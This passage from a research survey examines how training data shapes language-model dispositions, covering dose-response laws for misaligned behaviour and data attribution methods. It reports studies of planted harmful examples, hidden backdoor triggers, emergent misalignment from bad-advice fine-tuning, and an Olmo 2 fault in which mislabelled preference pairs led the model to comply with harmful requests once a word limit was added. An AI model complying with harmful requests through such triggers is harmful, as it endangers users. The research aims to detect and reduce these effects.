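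Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smallest models in each family and recorded predictions for the next larger one before measuring it. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Predictions improved when the fit included more model sizes. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 with six. An error of 0.02 is still fairly large for the best probes, since the predicted floor for the 32-billion-parameter model was only 0.065.

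In 45 cases where either more labels or a larger model would reach a target error, using the laws to choose between them gave the cheaper option 73% of the time. The best alternative, moving to a larger model once the current one stopped improving, did so 58% of the time. Wu and Wei also used the laws to choose between two types of probe for the 32-billion-parameter model. The laws predicted that the more complex type would become better at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

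However, these laws predict how easily a probe can read information from a model, but not how the model will act on it. They also don't account for pretraining data. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the error by 0.76 in one model family and by 0.93 in another, and the families differ in their corpora and in other ways. Researchers could find out how much of this difference comes from the data by training the same probes on models that differ only in their corpora.

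### A candidate law for a disposition

A similar law for a disposition could predict p, the probability that a model chooses a misaligned action, from three quantities: the number of parameters N, the total number of training tokens D, and the number m of tokens of some special text, such as documents about well-behaved AI. One candidate is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = L(N, D) + S(N) · x^h/(x^h + K^h)

x = m/(D/D₀)^γ

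Here x is the effective dose. The exponent γ determines whether number or share matters. If γ is 0, x is just the number of special tokens. If γ is 1, x is proportional to their share of the corpus. D₀ is a reference corpus size, such as 100 billion tokens, which fixes the units. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| L(N, D) | Log-odds with no special text | Train models of several sizes on ordinary text alone |
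| S(N) | Largest shift the text can cause, negative if it makes the model safer | Increase the dose until the effect levels off, and repeat at several model sizes |
| K | Effective dose that causes half of the largest shift | Try several doses at one size |
| h | How abruptly the effect appears as the dose rises | Try doses just above and below K |
| γ | Whether number or share matters | Add the same documents to corpora of different sizes, with N fixed |

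The log-odds scale keeps the law's predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, and the second term levels off, as Graf and colleagues' results did. The law fits their base models reasonably well with h = 1, γ = 0, a largest shift of 0.9 and K = 325,000 tokens. It would fit equally well with γ = 1 if K fell in proportion to model size.

Measuring the effect of a single dose reveals very little about the curve. In Tice and colleagues' base model, the aligned documents shifted the log-odds by −2.1 at a dose of about 5.5 billion tokens. With h = 1, this result fits a curve with a largest possible shift of −2.2, half of which occurs by 250 million tokens, but it also fits one with a largest possible shift of −4.2, half of which occurs by 5.5 billion. At 500 million tokens, the first curve predicts a shift of about −1.5 and the second about −0.35. The model would then make misaligned choices 16% of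 the time under the first curve and 37% under the second, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, so a run at this dose would easily show which curve is closer.

Researchers can estimate γ from the dose needed for half of the largest effect. Suppose that dose is 50 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. In a corpus of 400 billion, the dose would still be 50 million if γ is 0, but it would be 100 million if γ is 0.5 and 200 million if γ is 1.

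The fit should give less weight to noisier measurements. A difference of 3 percentage points between runs is about 0.12 in log-odds when the model chooses the misaligned action 45% of the time, but about 0.37 when it does so 9% of the time. Measuring very safe models to the same precision on this scale therefore takes more runs.

### Findings that already strain the law

Some effects may appear too abruptly for small experiments to detect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount of knowledge a model acquires from one part of a mixture can change suddenly as that part's share or the model's size increases. It also reports a power law relating model size to how often knowledge has to appear for a model to learn it. Souly and colleagues' results suggest a threshold too, since 250 documents worked and 100 did not. A large h can describe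 such a jump, but researchers can estimate h only if some of their doses fall close to the threshold. If the threshold also depends on model size, K has to change with N.

A second difficulty is that the formula can only rise or only fall as the dose increases. After preference optimisation, models trained on some toxic forum posts were less toxic than models trained on none or on larger amounts. To fit this result, the law would need another term for how the text changes the effect of post-training. Such a term might also explain the surprising improvement after post-training in the model whose training data included misaligned documents throughout.

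Effects may also not show up in small models. On moral dilemmas, the advantage of training on reflections from the beginning was clear at 3 billion parameters but not at 1.7 billion. If researchers fitted S(N) to the smaller models alone, they would predict almost no effect at any size. For Graf and colleagues' fine-tuned models, a law fitted to the smallest ones would instead overestimate the effect in larger ones. Token filtering has a growing effect in larger models, but this helps little with such predictions because researchers measured it in computation rather than in the probability of harmful behaviour.

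In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the documents depended on their timing and content as well as their amount. A developer who changes the kind of text, the stage of training at which it is added, or the post-training recipe would therefore have to fit K and S again. It would be more useful to know whether γ stays the same despite such changes, because if it does, developers could at least scale up a dose that had worked in a smaller corpus.

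### What the experiment would cost

The direct approach is to vary the dose at the model size Tice and colleagues used. Each of their runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so five doses with three seeds each would take about 300,000. At their cost of about $35,000 per model, the total would be roughly $525,000. These runs would give a good dose curve for one model size, but they couldn't show how the curve changes with N or whether γ is closer to 0 or 1, because every model would have the same size and the same amount of text.

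A grid of small models could measure both. For example, researchers could train models of 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 and 80 tokens per parameter, with the same five doses and three seeds. The doses would be fixed numbers of tokens, so that each appears in both a small and a large corpus. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, which gives these estimates:

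| Experiment | Runs | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five doses at 6.9 billion parameters | 15 | 300,000 |
| Grid of three small sizes | 90 | about 41,500 |
| One treated and one untreated model at 6.9 billion parameters, to test the forecast | 2 | 40,000 |

The estimate for the grid is probably a little rough, because small models don't always use processors as efficiently as large ones. But the same method predicts 356 hours for Graf and colleagues' largest run, which took about 290 if each of their machines had eight processors. The grid and the test together would take just over a quarter as long as the direct approach.

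The grid should be precise enough to show whether number or share matters if the text works as well in small models as it did at 6.9 billion parameters. For example, if the largest shift is −2.1, a model that makes misaligned choices 45% of the time without the text would make them 22% of the time at the dose that causes half the shift in the smaller corpus. With four times as much ordinary text, the rate would stay at 22% if only the number matters and rise to 35% if only the share matters. With three runs in each corpus and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the 13-point difference is about five standard errors.

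The main risk is that 2-billion-parameter models may not have a measurable disposition. Before training the whole grid, researchers could train a few models, some with no added text and some with the highest dose, and check that they can answer harmless questions in the same format. If they can't, the researchers would need to use larger models or measure a simpler property. A preference between two companies would be a poor substitute for honesty, but researchers could use it to test whether the formula works.

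Researchers could also avoid the cost of pretraining by using public collections of models. Chang and colleagues have already run jailbreak tests on the largest models in one such collection, DataDecide. If researchers gave the smaller models the same post-training and tests, they could measure how often results from the small models correctly predict which of two corpora will produce the large model that is easier to jailbreak. The success rate could easily be lower than on capability benchmarks, because jailbreak results vary so much between runs on the same corpus.

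These comparisons could not supply the constants in the candidate law. DataDecide's corpora differ in many ways at once, and its models all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The models that Zhang and colleagues planned to release are closer to a dose experiment. They include 105 checkpoints from before and after post-training, with up to four doses of planted text, but all had 100 billion training tokens. *Hubble* varies corpus size, which the other two do not. Replacing its inserted passages with documents about AI would directly test whether a disposition depends on the number of such documents or their share of the corpus.

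## Which documents are responsible for a behaviour?

Researchers use controlled experiments to test causes they already suspect. Tice and colleagues suspected that text about AI affects a model's behaviour, and Li, Chen and colleagues suspected the same of offensive forum posts, so each team varied that kind of text and trained new models. When a model misbehaves for a reason nobody has guessed, a developer doesn't know which of several billion documents to vary. Data attribution methods give each training document a score that estimates how much it contributed to a chosen behaviour. Someone still has to change the data and train again to confirm that a high-scoring document contributes to the behaviour.

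### Two meanings of "responsible"

Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse how removing a document would change a model on average, if a developer reshuffled the data and retrained, with how much that document affected one particular trained model. The answers can differ because text used late in training has more influence. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand similar stories about AI, and one training run happens to end with twenty of them. Those twenty may have strongly affected the resulting model. But removing them and retraining on reshuffled data would change little, because the other 980 stories remain and the new run would probably end with different text.

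A developer cleaning a corpus for a new model needs to know what retraining would do, while someone investigating a released model's failure needs to know what happened during that model's training run. For jailbreaks, these two questions could have very different answers, since Chang and colleagues found that a model's particular weaknesses depend far more on the training run than on the corpus.

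Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate of one's effect doesn't apply to the others. Several methods estimate the effect of a slight change in weight, but developers mostly want to delete documents or change the mixture.

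The direct approach is to retrain the model without each document in turn. For Olmo 3's web documents alone, that would take 9.7 billion training runs, so most methods work from an existing model.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Write φ for the behaviour, expressed as a number such as the log-probability of a harmful reply, and θ for the trained parameters. The influence of example z is

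−∇φ(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The test gradient, ∇φ(θ), measures how the behaviour changes as each parameter increases. The training gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ), measures how the loss on z changes, which determines the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse converts the push into a distance, because the same push moves a parameter further where the loss is nearly flat.

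A toy model has a single parameter, θ, which is also its prediction for every example. The training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on an example x is (θ − x)²/2. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4, and the curvature there is 1. If the behaviour of interest is the prediction itself, the test gradient is also 1. The training gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is −1 · 1 · (−6) = 6. Each example has a quarter of the weight, so removing the 10 should lower the prediction by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate has the right direction but understates the drop, because removing one example in four isn't a slight change.

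For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. A standard approximation called EK-FAC makes it manageable by treating the layers as independent of one another, and the activations within a layer as independent of the gradients. Even with this approximation, *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one H100. At that rate, scoring the 550 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used would take about 80,000 hours, four times as long as training one of their models. Batching, lower numerical precision and a 160-million-parameter proxy model cut the time per billion tokens to 7.5 hours, or about 4,100 hours for the same corpus.

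The formula also assumes that the model has been trained to a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

### Gradient similarity

A simpler method ignores curvature and compares the document's gradient with the behaviour's gradient. A document gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the behaviour more likely. TracIn adds up these comparisons over several checkpoints, so its scores are specific to one training run. LESS uses only the gradients of a small LoRA add-on, compresses them and corrects for the training algorithm. Both methods still need a gradient for every training example, and they assume that including curvature would not change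 the ranking much.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods by planting harmful examples in fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, 96% of the ten examples that LESS ranked highest were planted, compared with 2% for influence functions. Among the top 250, both found about a quarter. When the planted examples contained a hidden trigger instead, the share in LESS's top ten was only 6%. The paper's own method compares a model's activations at the end of the prompt, together with the direction they would have to change in to produce the reply. It found at least 99% in both tests. But the planted examples were similar to the test prompts, whereas the pretraining documents behind a behaviour may look nothing like it.

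### Matching words

OLMoTrace, a tool for the Olmo models, searches the training data for passages that also appear word for word in a model's reply. *TRACE* (Das, Jain and Chadha, 2025) describes the tool as relying on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the tool can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps.

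Building and storing the index takes the most resources, and each search is then very fast. The method relies on the assumption that shared wording reveals a source, which is reasonable for a rare phrase copied from a weapons manual but less so for a common one. In their own index of unsafe text, Das and colleagues ignore passages that occur more than three times.

Exact matching also misses documents that influenced a reply without sharing its words. Matlin and colleagues cite research on factual questions in which influential examples made the right kind of answer more likely without stating the fact. Matching is even less useful for dispositions, because the model's whole reply in a two-option test may be the letter "A".

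### Probes and concepts

Wording can also skew the results of gradient-based methods. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that had led a model to give violent advice about revenge. The reply also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and influence functions picked out examples about legal terms and tax relief. The team then measured influence on a concept instead of on the reply, representing the concept by a direction v in the model's activations, such as a probe for "evil". This method picked out examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

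They also showed that simpler scores follow from this one as approximations. Ignoring curvature and the way parameters affect activations leaves a comparison between v and the change in activations that a training example calls for. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples, excluding the calculation of the inverse Hessian that the first two methods need:

| Method | What it compares | Time |
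|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Training gradient and the gradient for one reply | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Training gradient and the gradient for the concept v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v and the difference between the training reply's activations and those of the model's own reply | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v and the training reply's activations | 57 seconds |

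The two faster methods assume that text that expresses a trait also teaches it. A story that condemns cruelty might score high for "evil" but teach the opposite. Both methods worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test, but were unreliable on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Concept Influence did best on all four harmful datasets that Kowal and colleagues tried.

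The vector filter selected the safest 5% of a set of ordinary post-training conversations. A model trained on only that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its "evil" score fell from 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. The score was already low, so there was little harm to remove.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. Agreement between methods from different families was low and varied with the task. Even methods from the same family agreed only moderately on the full ranking. A plausible list of documents is therefore weak evidence that those documents caused the behaviour, and the best check is to change the data and retrain the model.

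*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows why such a check matters for refusals. It estimates that a single training pair about violence also shifted how the model handled unrelated requests, such as ones about copyright, but it leaves retraining tests to future work.

### A hidden fault in Olmo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used attribution to find a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. They studied the preference optimisation of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on 378,341 pairs of replies. Other language models had written the replies, and GPT-4o had graded them.

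For a sample of user prompts, they ran the model's replies from before and after this training through the earlier model and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. They did the same for the accepted and rejected replies in each training pair. Grouping prompts and pairs with similar differences revealed several changes in behaviour. Some were harmless, such as bold headings. But the model had also begun to comply with harmful requests when the user added an innocent instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It complied 7.6% of the time with such an instruction and hardly ever without one. Many of the pairs most closely linked to this behaviour were mislabelled, with a harmful answer accepted and a refusal rejected.

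To test the link, Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts that triggered the fault and ranked all the pairs by their similarity to it. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated the training. The table shows how often the retrained models complied:

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
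|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Probe | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language model as judge of toxicity | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

All three methods beat random removal, so the pairs they found contribute to the fault. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because each figure seems to come from one retrained model and the random removals ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%. The probe's lead over the judge after 30,000 removals is smaller than that range, and with only 3,000 removals the probe did worst of the three. The probe's clearest advantage is that it costs less than the other methods.

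Swapping labels also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, and swapping the labels of random pairs lowered it about as much. Removing pairs caused no such loss.

### Unequal influence in emergent misalignment

In the Olmo 2 case, mislabelled pairs were scattered among ordinary ones. Emergent misalignment raises a harder problem, because every fine-tuning example is bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues asked whether some of those examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of their test questions. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each choice of which fifth to remove.

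Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate, but removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on only the most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The influence scores were therefore informative across the whole dataset. A classifier that rated the harmfulness of each example captured only part of that information.

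Scores from one model were less useful for other models. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had a smaller effect than using Olmo's own. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than using the scores.

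### What has been shown for pretraining data

These retraining results all concern fine-tuning or post-training datasets, which are small enough to score in full and retrain on. The clearest validated case for pretraining data is narrower, with Coalson and colleagues using influence functions to reduce toxic language in models trained from scratch on a billion tokens of web text.

Their first attempt mostly failed. They scored each document by its influence on a set of toxic replies, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but raised the model's perplexity by 21%. Many influential documents contained mostly harmless text, and common words such as "the" contributed to their scores.

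The team then made three changes. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless replies from its influence on toxic ones, so that common words no longer stood out. They selected individual tokens with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus, instead of whole documents. During training, they penalised the model for predicting these tokens. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%. Deleting documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged reduced that share only to 36%.

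This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution, because one method penalised tokens and the other deleted documents. Penalising tokens chosen by a classifier that needs little compute might work as well. One classifier both helped choose the toxic examples and judged the results. With a different classifier, aimed at subtler hostility, the share fell from 56% to 23%. The treatment also raised the model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, a substantial loss of quality.

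Scores from the smallest model worked nearly as well for larger models, unlike the scores for emergent misalignment. Toxic words are visible in the text, so scores from different models may easily agree, whereas the effect of bad advice may depend more on what a model has already learned. No comparable retraining test on pretraining data exists for dispositions.

### Should influential documents be the next to train on?

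Matlin and colleagues argue that if a developer uses attribution to find the documents that taught a model a good behaviour, more documents like them are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. The model may have nothing left to learn from the text that first taught it a skill, while text that was once too difficult may have become useful. A document's value therefore depends on the checkpoint, the data mixture and how much training remains. Their position paper reports no new experiments.

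They propose using attribution to find a *property* of useful text, turning that property into a selection rule that takes little compute, and testing the rule on a new corpus. They would compare it with simpler selection methods given the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution. They accept that their position fails if the rule does no better. Influence scores for toxicity have not yet passed such a test, because the transfer between models used the same tokens from the same corpus.

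### When there is no short list

Some behaviours may have no short list of responsible documents. Suppose a million documents together raise the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 2, each by the same amount. Deleting a thousand of them would lower the log-odds by 0.002. For a model that makes such choices 45% of the time, the rate would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, which is too little for any affordable experiment to detect.

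Redundancy makes individual scores even harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. Removing any one example from the full set would then change almost nothing, so its influence in the retraining sense is close to zero, even though the examples together clearly cause the misalignment. Ranking the examples also has a practical limit, since their model was still misaligned 40% of the time without the worst fifth.

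The objection is weaker for behaviours that come from only a few documents, such as responses to the hidden triggers that Souly and colleagues planted. Rare facts and memorised passages probably come from few documents too, but a general disposition probably doesn't, because it could draw on millions of stories and arguments.

For such behaviours, groups of documents are a better target. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that a few of the models that wrote Olmo 2's training replies were over-represented among the harmful pairs. Removing all the pairs from the worst four models lowered the compliance rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method used to pick those models. A developer can apply a rule like this without scoring every document again. But adding up individual scores doesn't reliably give a group's effect, as Matlin and colleagues note, so each group needs its own retraining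 test.

Researchers could use Tice and colleagues' models for a first test of whether attribution methods work for dispositions. The team added misaligned documents in an extra phase of training, and these are a known cause of the models' misaligned choices. Researchers could mix these documents with ordinary ones from the same phase and see which methods rank the misaligned ones highest. A method that can't find them is unlikely to find weaker influences in ordinary web text.
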